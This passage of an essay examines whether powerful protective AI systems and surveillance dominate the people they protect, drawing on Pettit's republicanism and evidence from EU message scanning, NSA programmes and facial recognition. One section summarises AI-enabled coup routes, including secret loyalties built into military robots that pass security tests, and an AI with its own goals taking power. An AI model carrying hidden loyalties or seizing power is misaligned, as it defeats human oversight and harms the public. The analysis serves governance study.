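Dworkin was more permissive. In a 1972 essay, "Paternalism", he pointed out that people sometimes want protection from their own future choices. Odysseus, for example, told his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore his orders to release him when he heard the Sirens. Dworkin thought reasonable people might agree to some paternalistic laws as a kind of insurance against dangerous and irreversible decisions. But he put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to choose the method that restricts liberty least, even if it costs more.

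Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes a protector that ignores all these limits. Robots arrive in a small town with a single directive, "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They do every job better than people can. Then they forbid anything that might cause an injury, such as driving a car or using a sharp knife. They also treat unhappiness as a harm and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, who had hoped to end war, tries to destroy the machinery that controls them, but he fails and they operate on him too. The story ends with the main character sitting idle and pretending to be content.

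The robots are not cruel, and each of their prohibitions prevents some injuries. But their directive tells them both to obey people and to protect them, and they put protection first. Mill's principle would rule out most of what they do. If the inventor had added it to the directive, the townspeople would have recovered their cars and knives. They still would not have been independent, because the robots would have decided who was a danger to others, and nobody in the town could have overruled or dismissed them.

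A paternalistic rule need not dominate anyone, either. A seat belt law is partly for drivers' own good, but in a working democracy voters can repeal it and a driver can challenge a fine in court.

### From protection to control

Republican ideas suggest an argument against very powerful protectors, which has four steps:

1. A system that can stop any attacker can overpower any person or group.
2. It can therefore also overpower the people it protects.
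3. They have no way to check how the system or its operator treats them.
4. People under a power they cannot check are unfree, however well it behaves.

Step 1 is true only of some kinds of protection. A vaccine stops a virus without giving doctors control over the people who receive it, and d/acc appeals partly because it favours such tools. The step is more plausible for systems that protect by acting on people, for example by arresting them, freezing their accounts or disabling their computers. Even then, a system that can defeat attackers cannot always control a population. A thousand police robots might defeat any gang in a city of a million people and still be unable to govern the city if 100,000 residents refused to cooperate. But a guardian able to repel hostile armies or rogue AIs would probably be strong enough to control the city.

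Step 2 also depends on what the system can sense and do. An anti-aircraft battery can destroy a bomber, but it cannot find out who attended a meeting. Engineers might later connect it to cameras and armed drones, but Pettit distinguishes having power over people from being able to acquire it. People are under an agent's power if it could interfere with them now if it wanted to. If it would first have to acquire the means, they only face a risk of coming under its power, and how much that should worry them depends on how likely it is. An operator who could turn a fraud detector against political donors by changing one setting already has the power, while one who would need a new law, new data and a year of engineering does not.

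Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, since weaker institutions often control stronger ones. An army could easily defeat a parliament by force, but in many countries it obeys parliament. Soldiers are used to obeying the law, courts can punish officers, and a general who plans a coup needs thousands of other people to go along with it. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

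Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or a military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him.
- Developers could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later obey the people who made them.
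- A few officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking to gain power until they could seize the state.

Buterin's worry about robot armies resembles the case of the loyal replacements. Secret loyalties are harder to guard against, because a government might buy a security force in good faith, inspect it carefully and still miss them. No one has yet carried out a coup in any of these ways, and the argument depends on AI becoming able to do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists. If it does, a defensive system could weaken a country's freedom even if the government's commands stay the same. For example, if AI replaces police officers who would sometimes have refused orders, the government gains power.

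Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Developers could also train security systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore something like the check provided by soldiers who can refuse them. But someone would have to decide in advance which orders the system should treat as unlawful, and that person would gain some of the power the refusal was meant to limit.

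The leader of such a coup might not keep power for long. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that he would have to trust the AI to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, he would have made it much easier for the AI to take power.

### Is unused power enough to make people unfree?

Some critics reject step 4, the philosophical claim. Simpson describes an example by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, in which a gentle giant could overpower everyone in the land but keeps to himself, gathers food and meditates. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free. On this view, people's freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a guardian that would almost certainly never interfere would leave people almost entirely free.

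Pettit agrees that people have more reason to worry as interference becomes more likely. He thinks they also have a separate complaint about being under someone's power, which remains however unlikely interference is. Many people share this intuition about the slave but not about the giant, perhaps partly because the slave's master has a legal claim over him, whereas the giant claims nothing. A guardian with official authority to watch and detain people seems closer to the master.

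The two sides disagree less in practice. Suppose nobody can dismiss a guardian, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it or its operator turns against the people it protects. The chance of this happening within fifty years is about 40 per cent. Developers cannot reliably estimate the yearly risk for a powerful AI, and they cannot measure the goodwill of operators not yet born. So even someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference has good reason to want a check on the guardian.

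The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that power is the real problem. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks people mainly object to being another person's inferior, as slaves and members of low castes are. He finds unequal power less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if it is brief, limited to certain contexts or easy to escape. He also thinks that only individual people can be someone's superior, which includes a state's officials but not the state itself.

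Pettit replies with the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by regretting his power and never using it, and no one would need to change the law. Pettit thinks this leaves out Nora's main complaint, that everything depends on Torvald.

Pettit's complaint would apply in full to a guardian such as Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would rule with no officials behind it. Kolodny's main complaint would not apply if only people can be superiors, because the machine could not then make anyone inferior. He does accept that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself.

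### The coalition objection

Simpson raises the more general worry that republican freedom may be impossible for anyone. In one example, a slave has three masters, none strong enough to control him alone, though any two could do it together. All three are kind, and none plans to join another against him. Simpson argues that if one kindly master dominates a slave, these three do too, because only their goodwill protects him. The slave also has the same reason to ingratiate himself with them as he would with a single master.

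A few neighbours acting together could overpower almost anybody. The state can protect people from their neighbours, but then someone must protect them from the state. Pettit gives this job to the people as a whole, who can vote, protest and in the last resort revolt. However, if the people are strong enough to restrain a state, they are also strong enough to crush any individual. Simpson concludes that institutions alone cannot secure freedom, which also depends on other people's civic virtue.

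Lovett and Pettit answer that people do not have joint power merely because they could act together. They give the example of a woman who jogs through a park each evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully. Even if two of them secretly want to, they have no joint power over her until they know about each other's wishes and share a plan, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society it is risky to ask a neighbour to join in an assault, so they will probably never learn that they want the same thing.

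These conditions already hold in other places. Lovett and Pettit describe a black customer who enters a café full of white people in the American South of the early twentieth century. Everyone there knows that if one white customer tells the black customer to leave, the others will help enforce it. The white customers dominate the black customer even if nobody says a word. In Simpson's own, similar example, a Dalit, a member of the lowest-ranked group in India's caste system, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use, in a place where people have lynched Dalits for doing so.

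The same reasoning explains how the people might restrain a government without dominating individuals. In a healthy democracy, protesters against an illegal seizure of power can expect others to join them, and civic groups know how to organise. The people have no comparable plan for persecuting a random citizen, and anyone who proposed one would meet opposition. In his 2026 paper, Pettit compares the people to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. Kolodny objects that the people could stop restraining the state and let it persecute individuals. Pettit replies that they have no shared plan for that either.

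This is a good answer for a random citizen, but it is much less reassuring for a minority that many people already dislike, because that hostility can give people the shared knowledge and the plan to act against it. Popular control therefore also needs courts and rights that protect unpopular people.

Defensive AI could change who can act together. A system that reads messages could catch two would-be attackers as soon as one of them contacted the other, which would make the jogger freer. But protesters also need to find one another and agree on a time and place. If the operator used the system against them, the people could no longer restrain their government, even if their opinions had not changed. The operator could then safely do things it had not dared to do before.

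### Can a machine dominate anyone?

Pettit's account of agency partly answers whether a protective AI can itself dominate people. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some agents only follow ready-made plans for a limited set of situations, while others can work out new plans. A program that checks uploaded pictures against a list has one fixed routine, and the power over users belongs to whoever chooses the list and decides what happens after a match. An AI that devises its own responses to unfamiliar threats fits Pettit's definition much better, and could in principle dominate people.

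Pettit adds that a dominator must be aware of its power, because someone who does not know that he can interfere cannot do so at will. A natural equivalent for an AI would be representing interference as one of its options, for example by considering whether to lock a resident's door. It is less clear whether awareness in Pettit's sense requires more, such as consciousness.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, focuses instead on the people who develop and deploy AI in areas such as healthcare and public administration, and argues that they dominate the people their systems affect. Maas attributes this to three causes. Developers and deployers make the important decisions, the systems are often too opaque for anyone to hold them to account, and wider social structures make the decisions hard to challenge. Making a system easier to explain would therefore not be enough, since a patient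 might understand a decision and still be unable to change it. Maas proposes "design for non-domination", which means considering the law, politics and economics around a system as well as its code.

Simpson mentions in passing that machines might one day provide protection that does not depend on anybody's will. This would escape his coalition objection, because no group could withdraw the protection or turn it into a weapon. But if nobody could redirect the machine, nobody could correct it either, as with the townspeople in Williamson's story, and if somebody could correct it, the protection would depend on that person's will. The best available arrangement is probably a machine that people can correct only through a procedure that no single person controls.

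### Five tests

These arguments suggest five practical tests for deciding whether a defensive system dominates the people it protects.

- **Limited scope.** The system should be unable to interfere with basic liberties beyond what its task requires. Pettit gives the example of lifeguards, who follow set plans for rescuing swimmers, but who would dominate people on the beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. The test looks at what the system can do, and not only at its instructions.
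- **Revocability.** The protected should be able to suspend or replace the system by a known procedure that works without the cooperation of the system or its operator. They must also be free to organise in order to use it.
- **Contestability.** Anyone the system acts against should be able to challenge the decision before someone independent who can reverse it. Pettit has a "tough-luck test" for government decisions, which applies here too. People who lose should have good reason to think that they were unlucky, and not that the decision depended on officials' hostility. A man whose account the system has frozen should be able to establish that it would have frozen anyone's account after the same transactions.
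- **Exit.** People should be able to leave the system's reach without giving up basic liberties. A home alarm passes, since its owner can cancel the contract. A system that covers every phone network in a country does not.
- **Divided control.** No single person or organisation should be able to direct the system alone.

Kolodny's view also supports the tests for scope and exit, since he thinks power is less objectionable when it is limited and easy to escape. But exit is often impractical, because a person who opts out of a city's bomb detection may put her neighbours at risk, and everyone has to live under some state. The other tests matter more where exit is impossible.

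Divided control gives less protection than it seems to. Simpson imagines a nuclear missile that three officials can launch only by turning their keys at the same moment. The officials know one another, and the launch procedure gives them a shared plan, so by Lovett and Pettit's own standard they are a team that is ready to act. If all three are friends of the same president, requiring three keys is hardly better than requiring one. The arrangement works best if the keyholders owe their jobs to different bodies and have different interests.

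### Two cities

Arden and Belmont are imagined cities, each with a million residents. Arden has a benign AI guardian that controls the police robots, can read every message and bank transfer, and prevents every murder. It has never treated anyone unfairly or meddled in politics. Its designers made it impossible to switch off so that no criminal or tyrant could disable it. Belmont has a weaker AI guardian, which watches public places and sends human officers. It prevents 45 of about 50 attempted murders a year. The elected council can suspend it by a majority vote, a court hears complaints, and separate organisations run the cameras and the police. Residents can keep its sensors out of their homes.

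Arden fails the test of limited scope because its guardian can intervene in almost any part of a resident's life. It also fails the tests of revocability and divided control. The guardian considers complaints and sometimes changes its mind, but it is the judge in its own case. Residents are free to leave, which counts in the city's favour, although that freedom would be worth little if the neighbouring cities adopted the same guardian. Someone who organised a petition to remove the guardian would come to no harm, but only because the guardian permitted it.

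Belmont does better on every test, but it is not safe from domination. Suppose the council's majority sent most of the cameras and officers to a district that votes for the opposition. Pettit uses a nearly identical case to show how a local council could dominate some of its residents. The power to dismiss the guardian would not help that district, because the majority holds that power. The district would have to rely on the court and on rules that require the council to treat all districts alike.

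Arden's defenders could argue that its residents approved the guardian in a free vote. In a similar case, Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. An irrevocable vote also binds children who took no part in it. Odysseus's instructions to his sailors were much safer, because they expired once the ship had passed the Sirens.

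The defenders' better argument is that five people are murdered in Belmont each year. Republicans cannot ignore these deaths, because a killer takes away all of a victim's liberties, and a gang that terrorises a street dominates everyone who lives there. Lovett and Pettit want institutions that make non-domination as likely as possible, and that includes protection from private violence. Belmont is still the better choice for a republican because its guardian is nearly as effective as Arden's. If it prevented only 5 murders out of 50 and gangs ruled half the city, its residents might be more dominated than Arden's. If it let through an engineered plague, the council that has the power to dismiss it might not survive.

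Belmont must also keep the ability to do without its guardian. If the police force shrinks and its officers lose their skills, the council will still have the legal right to suspend the system but will be afraid to do so. The city could reduce this danger by keeping enough trained officers to work without the guardian for several weeks, and by switching it off from time to time to make sure they can.

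## Surveillance for protection

Belmont's limits on where its guardian may watch let some attackers through, so a city that adopts such limits has to decide how much monitoring to accept for its safety. That depends partly on how much the monitoring achieves, which people often overestimate when the threat is rare, and partly on how it affects people who have done nothing wrong.

### What counts as surveillance

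Surveillance is the systematic monitoring of people to influence, manage or act against them. In *Surveillance Studies* (2007), the sociologist David Lyon includes protection among the purposes of surveillance, so a system that protects people can still be a form of surveillance.

Watching for danger differs from surveillance because it need not produce information about anyone in particular. A smoke alarm monitors the air, and a laboratory that tests a town's sewage for a virus can detect an outbreak without learning who is ill. A lifeguard does watch people, but only for signs of drowning, and she soon forgets most of them. If she recorded who came to the beach with whom and gave the list to the police, she would be carrying out surveillance. So would the laboratory if it tested the sewage from a single house for drugs.

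The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to judge such changes. In her 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people often share private facts, and object when those facts travel in ways that break the norms of the setting in which they shared them. She therefore doesn't equate privacy with secrecy or with complete control over facts about oneself. She describes a flow of information by five features: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or under a warrant.

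A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist. Telling her employer the same thing would violate her privacy because the recipient is different. Likewise, customers expect a bank to examine their payments for fraud, but not to search the same payments for gifts to a mosque and send the police a list of donors. They would object to this even if the list were strongly encrypted.

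Nissenbaum treats a broken norm as a warning, but not as proof that the new flow of information is wrong. She also asks whether the new flow serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. She needs this second step because some established norms are bad, such as the old custom of treating violence within a marriage as a private affair. Her approach gives less guidance where norms have not yet formed. A conversation with a chatbot resembles a diary, a web search and a visit to a doctor, and people disagree about which norms should govern an AI company that checks such conversations for signs of danger.

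### When only a machine reads the messages

In December 2005, after the press revealed that the NSA had been intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants, the judge Richard Posner defended this kind of monitoring in the Washington Post. He argued that agencies collect far too much for people to read, so computers must sift it first, and that this sifting cannot invade anyone's privacy because a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the sifting protects privacy, because it keeps people from reading most messages.

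This argument has some merit. Much of what people fear from a snooper, such as gossip, contempt or blackmail, requires someone who understands what they have read. Hardly anyone minds that a spam filter scans all their email.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied to such arguments in his 2014 essay "Surveillance by Algorithm". He argued that people undress in front of a dog without embarrassment because they know the dog will not tell anyone. A computer can store what it has processed and pass it on, so they cannot know that nobody will ever look. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had made a different objection in 2007, that embarrassment was only one of the harms. People also suffer, he thought, when an institution uses information about them to make decisions they can neither see nor correct. A program that freezes a bank account does this kind of harm even if no employee ever opens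 the file.

Officials who could open anyone's messages at will would also be in the position of the kindly master, however rarely they looked.

Much of this dispute depends on what happens after the machine has read a message. A spam filter moves mail into a folder for the person who receives it. If a scanner immediately discarded every innocent message, and nobody could make it do otherwise, Posner would be nearly right about those messages. He would be wrong about a scanner that keeps copies for later searches or reports suspicious messages to the police. EU legislators have gone further in *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a law on scanning messages for child abuse. In its preamble, they accept that the scanning interferes with the rights of all users, not only those it reports.

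### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose people send 10 billion messages a day, and one in a million, or 10,000, is criminal. A scanner that catches 99 per cent of the criminal messages finds 9,900. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it raises about 10 million false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

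The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of messages that are criminal. Let *s* be the share of criminal messages the scanner catches and *f* the share of innocent messages it wrongly flags. Then the share of alarms that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When threats are rare, raising the detection rate *s* barely changes the share of alarms that are correct. Perfect detection would catch 100 more real cases a day, but the 10 million false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about one in a million, roughly the base rate of threats.

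Someone also has to review the alarms. At 30 seconds each, this would take more than 83,000 hours a day, or about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all of that time reading the private messages of innocent people, which Posner thought the machine would prevent.

Operators can improve these results by rechecking each alarm or by scanning fewer people. The targeted scanner in the table examines only messages from people the police already suspect. Together, these suspects send a million messages a day, of which one in 1,000 is criminal.

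| Design | Real cases found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, one check | 9,900 | about 10 million | 0.1% |
| Everyone, plus a second check that makes independent errors at the same rates | 9,801 | about 10,000 | 49.5% |
| Everyone, plus a second check that removes only 90% of false alarms | 9,801 | about 1 million | 1% |
| Suspects only, one check | 990 | 999 | 49.8% |

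A second check helps much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two programs trained on similar pictures may both mistake a parent's photograph of a baby in the bath for abuse, so the second adds little. Targeting works without a second check and leaves almost everybody alone, but in this example it finds only 990 of the 10,000 criminal messages. It also requires the police to have some other reason to suspect the people they target.

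### Scanning private messages in the European Union

The EU has spent more than four years arguing about a system of this kind. The error rate is disputed and depends on what the scanner is looking for. To find known abuse pictures, a service compares codes, as described earlier. According to *Chat Control*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, the European Commission has repeatedly claimed that this method wrongly flags only one picture in 50 billion. At that rate, 10 billion pictures a day would produce one false alarm every five days. Bart Preneel, a professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, reports that the codes wrongly match up to 10 per cent of pictures, especially those showing only a face. Apple and Microsoft have confirmed his results, according to Root.cz.

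His figure probably describes difficult kinds of picture rather than ordinary traffic. Otherwise, a single service with 100 million pictures a day would flag up to 10 million, far more than companies report. But his figure still casts doubt on the Commission's number, since family photographs often show faces.

New abuse images and grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, are much harder to detect because there is no list to compare them with. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists wrote to EU negotiators in December 2026, saying that nobody can currently build a reliable detector for these with an error rate below a few per cent. If "a few" means 3 per cent, scanning 10 billion messages a day would produce 300 million false alarms a day. Dan Sexton, the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds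 and removes abuse images, has dismissed such criticisms as misconceptions about how the detection works.

A 2002 EU directive protects the confidentiality of messages. Since December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps, so companies need an exemption to scan messages on these services. A temporary exemption ran from 2021 until 3 April 2026. It lapsed because Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against extending it (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*).

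In July members also voted 314 to 276 to reject a replacement, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*, but rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes. The digital rights network EDRi complains in *The Chat Control 1.0 saga* that more than 100 members were away and that each absence in effect counted in favour. The replacement became law later that month and runs until 3 April 2028.

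It allows companies to scan unencrypted text, pictures and data about who contacts whom, but it does not oblige them to. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently do so, according to the German report *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* ("Civil society warns of an expansion of surveillance"). The law excludes audio, and it excludes communications with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies that rely on it must meet several conditions:

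- They must use the least intrusive technology available. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that suggest abuse, and must not be able to work out what a conversation is about.
- A person must confirm any suspected grooming, or any picture not already identified as abuse material, before the company reports it. A match with a known picture needs no such confirmation.
- They must delete data about a suspected case within 12 months at most, and let users complain.
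- They must publish yearly reports with the number and rate of false alarms for each technology.

Requiring human confirmation adds a second check where the error rate is highest, but it also means that an employee reads the message. The yearly reports could do more to settle the argument than another open letter, because both sides have so far mostly cited laboratory results and claims by interested parties.

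A permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let national authorities seek orders forcing services, including encrypted ones, to scan. Member state governments, negotiating through the Council, dropped compulsory scanning in 2025 and want to make voluntary scanning permanent. Parliament wants judge-approved searches that target suspects and look for known material. According to Tomas Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) ("EU Council apparently wants to use tricks for more surveillance"), the talks were stuck on this point in late November, and officials were discussing how to get round Parliament's negotiators.

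*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reported on 1 December that negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the voluntary scanning scheme. But a proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council leaked the same day, and the German Bar Association warned that it would remove the scheme's explicit protection for encryption. Companies could then scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. As of 2 December nothing was settled, and the parties planned to meet again on 8 December.

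The strongest reason against limiting searches to suspects is that scanning may be how the police find the suspects. The EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a press release from the centre-right party in the European Parliament, attributes up to 99 per cent of reports of abuse material to voluntary scanning, and four out of five criminal investigations to those reports. If so, Parliament's plan could cut off much of the information needed to justify the warrants it relies on. The Council shares this fear and, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* ("EU states and Parliament still at odds"), insists that detections should not fall below their present level.

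These figures are weaker than they look, though, because they count reports and investigations, not correct reports or rescued children. The EPP also claims that the lapse in the spring lost up to 55,000 reports a day, but Root.cz writes that the big companies had announced they would keep scanning regardless. Police forces could give better evidence by publishing how many investigations ended in a conviction or found a child in danger, and how many of those would have started anyway.

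### What bulk collection found in the United States

From 2006, the NSA used a court order to collect records of nearly all telephone calls in the United States. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about one number could look up every number it had been in contact with, then their contacts, then theirs. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, pointed out in 2014 that if each number had 75 new contacts, one such search would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

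The board examined the classified cases that officials cited in support of the programme and found none involving a threat to the United States in which it had concretely changed the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali armed group and was not planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might well have found him without it. The board recommended ending the programme, with two of its five members disagreeing, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

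Later in 2014 the board reviewed surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and reached a very different conclusion. Under Section 702 the NSA targets particular foreigners abroad, about 89,000 in 2013, and collects the content of their communications from American companies. The board found that this surveillance had helped to uncover unknown terrorists and plots, and had provided the initial lead in about 30 cases. One well-known success was the discovery of the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway.

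The contrast fits the base-rate calculation, but it doesn't prove that targeting was the reason. Section 702 also gave analysts the content of messages, which reveals more than a list of calls. The surveillance isn't narrow either, because foreign targets talk to Americans and the NSA therefore collects many Americans' messages without a warrant. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended requiring court approval to search for those messages.

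### Cameras and faces

Evidence on cameras in public places is more favourable. The criminologists Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh, David Farrington and Amanda Thomas pooled 40 years of evaluations in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019). Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks and was not significant for violent crime. Schemes worked better when someone watched the pictures live and when the cameras came with other measures, such as better lighting or more police.

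Recorded camera footage lets officers look back after a crime, while live facial recognition lets them search for people as they pass a camera. Software converts each passing face into measurements, compares them with a watchlist, and alerts an officer if the resemblance exceeds a threshold. The officer then compares the faces and decides whether to stop the person. On 6 January 2026, police in Ilford, east London, ran the system for six hours with a watchlist of 16,843 people. According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the cameras captured about 18,285 faces and the system produced 12 alerts, all correct, which led to seven arrests.

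The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the London force made 962 arrests this way between September 2024 and September 2025. The force scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003 per cent. If the arrests followed correct alerts, at most about one alert in a hundred was false. By the formula, this is far better than the message scanner in the example because the false alert rate is more than 300 times lower and police made an arrest for about one face in every 3,000, while only one message in a million was criminal.

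The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people. The police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The sample is small, but even if half the people who walked past had been black, eight or more of the ten alerts would concern black people by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, and less often if the share were lower. Outsiders can't judge the imbalance properly unless the force publishes the ethnic mix of the people who walked past its cameras.

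The results of live facial recognition depend heavily on where police put the cameras. In Croydon, south London, officers fixed them to lampposts for six months, scanned 470,000 faces and made 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The railway police scanned over 500,000 faces at some of London's busiest stations between February and July 2026. The system produced one alert, which was false, and led to no arrests. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the trial cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time.

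The police say that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Arrest numbers are also a poor measure of the cameras' effect, since police might have caught many of the same people by visiting their homes. Police inspectors have suggested that forces do not collect the data needed to judge how much facial recognition helps their investigations, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

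The same article describes an audit of the London force by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The most urgent faults concerned retrospective facial recognition, which compares a picture from an investigation with stored police images. The auditors could not confirm that investigators were following the rules for deleting the pictures they searched with. This use is less visible than a van and a warning sign in the street, because people have no way of knowing that someone has searched for their face in a database.

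### How people behave when they may be watched

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear the consequences of being seen doing it. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

In June 2013 the press began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compares the monthly readership of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "al-Qaeda", before and after the disclosures began. Readership had been rising, but it dropped suddenly, by nearly 30 per cent on one estimate, and then continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

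The study counts page views rather than people, so it can't show why any reader stayed away. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had pushed it up two months earlier. But the economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a related fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government, which makes coincidence less likely.

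If Penney is right, Posner missed a harm that occurs even when no human reads the data. Almost none of these people had attracted an analyst's attention, and reading an encyclopedia is legal, yet many of them stopped. The drop followed the revelations, not the start of the collection, so better secrecy would spare people the fear. But it would also keep them from objecting to the programme, voting against it or challenging it in court, so it would fail the test of contestability.

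The deterrent effect of surveillance probably varies with the kind of monitoring. A camera in a car park deters thieves and few others. Cameras that can identify every person at a demonstration, or a device like Bostrom's freedom tag, might deter many people from protesting peacefully.

### Necessity and proportionality

The European Convention on Human Rights has a test for weighing such effects against protection. Article 8 protects private life and correspondence, and a state may interfere with them only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim such as national security or preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity means that no milder measure would achieve the aim. Proportionality means that the interference does not do excessive harm relative to the harm it prevents.

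*Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021, applied the test to the British side of the programmes that Snowden had revealed. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ was intercepting large volumes of traffic from undersea cables. The court held that states may intercept communications in bulk to find foreign threats they do not yet know about. It divided the process into four stages:

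1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps them for a short time.
2. Computers search them for selectors, such as an email address.
3. Analysts examine what the search has picked out.
4. The agency stores the results, uses them and may share them.

Article 8 applies at every stage, and the interference grows as the process advances. The court thought intercepting messages and immediately discarding them was not a particularly significant interference. This places the court between Posner and his critics, since it treats a machine's sifting as an interference, but a much smaller one than an analyst's reading.

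The state must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset, and another independent body must supervise it and review it afterwards. The British system failed because a minister authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not set out the categories of selectors, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for selectors linked to a particular person. The court also found that the system gave too little protection to journalists' confidential material. By then Britain had passed a new law under which judges review such warrants.

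Under the ruling, much depends on the quality of the safeguards, and critics, including one of the judges, thought it made bulk surveillance too easy to justify. The ruling also concerned foreign intelligence, whereas message scanning in the EU is meant to find criminals among ordinary users. The EU's own court has been stricter. Mondaq's *Chat Control* summarises the court's rulings that states may not require the indiscriminate storage of traffic and location data unless they face a serious threat to national security. Those rulings cover such records, not the content of messages, which is usually more sensitive.

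Operators often lack the evidence needed to pass this test. It would be hard to show that the American telephone programme was necessary, because the board found almost nothing that a milder method would have missed. The same is true of the station cameras on the results so far. The case for the Croydon cameras is stronger, provided that ordinary policing would not have made the same arrests. Scanning for known abuse pictures has a serious aim and may have a low error rate, so the case for it depends largely on whether targeted searches could find enough of the same offenders. Scanning for grooming is very hard to justify as proportionate with an error rate of a few per cent.

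### Designs that see less

Engineers can reduce some of these conflicts, for example by processing data where it is collected and sending out only the result. A phone can warn a child about a nude picture without telling its manufacturer, and a camera can count people in a station without transmitting their faces.

Scanning on the device is more controversial when the device reports its owner. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of codes for known abuse pictures before uploading them to its storage service. Cryptography would hide individual matches from both the owner and Apple, and the company could examine the matching pictures only when an account had about 30 of them. Requiring 30 matches is like adding many more checks, so Apple could claim that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. As in the table, the claim assumes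 that errors are independent, and an account full of similar photographs of one baby might break that assumption. Researchers soon produced harmless pictures that shared a code with quite different ones. Apple shelved the plan and abandoned it in 2022.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, protects individuals by adding random noise to results. A simple version can be used to survey a city about illegal drug use. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A user says "yes" with a probability of 3/4 and a non-user with a probability of 1/4, so no single answer proves whether that person uses the drug. But if *p* is the share of users, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 30 per cent say "yes", about 10 per cent use the drug.

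A method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. In the survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of their response by a factor of at most 3, so ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy and a noisier result.

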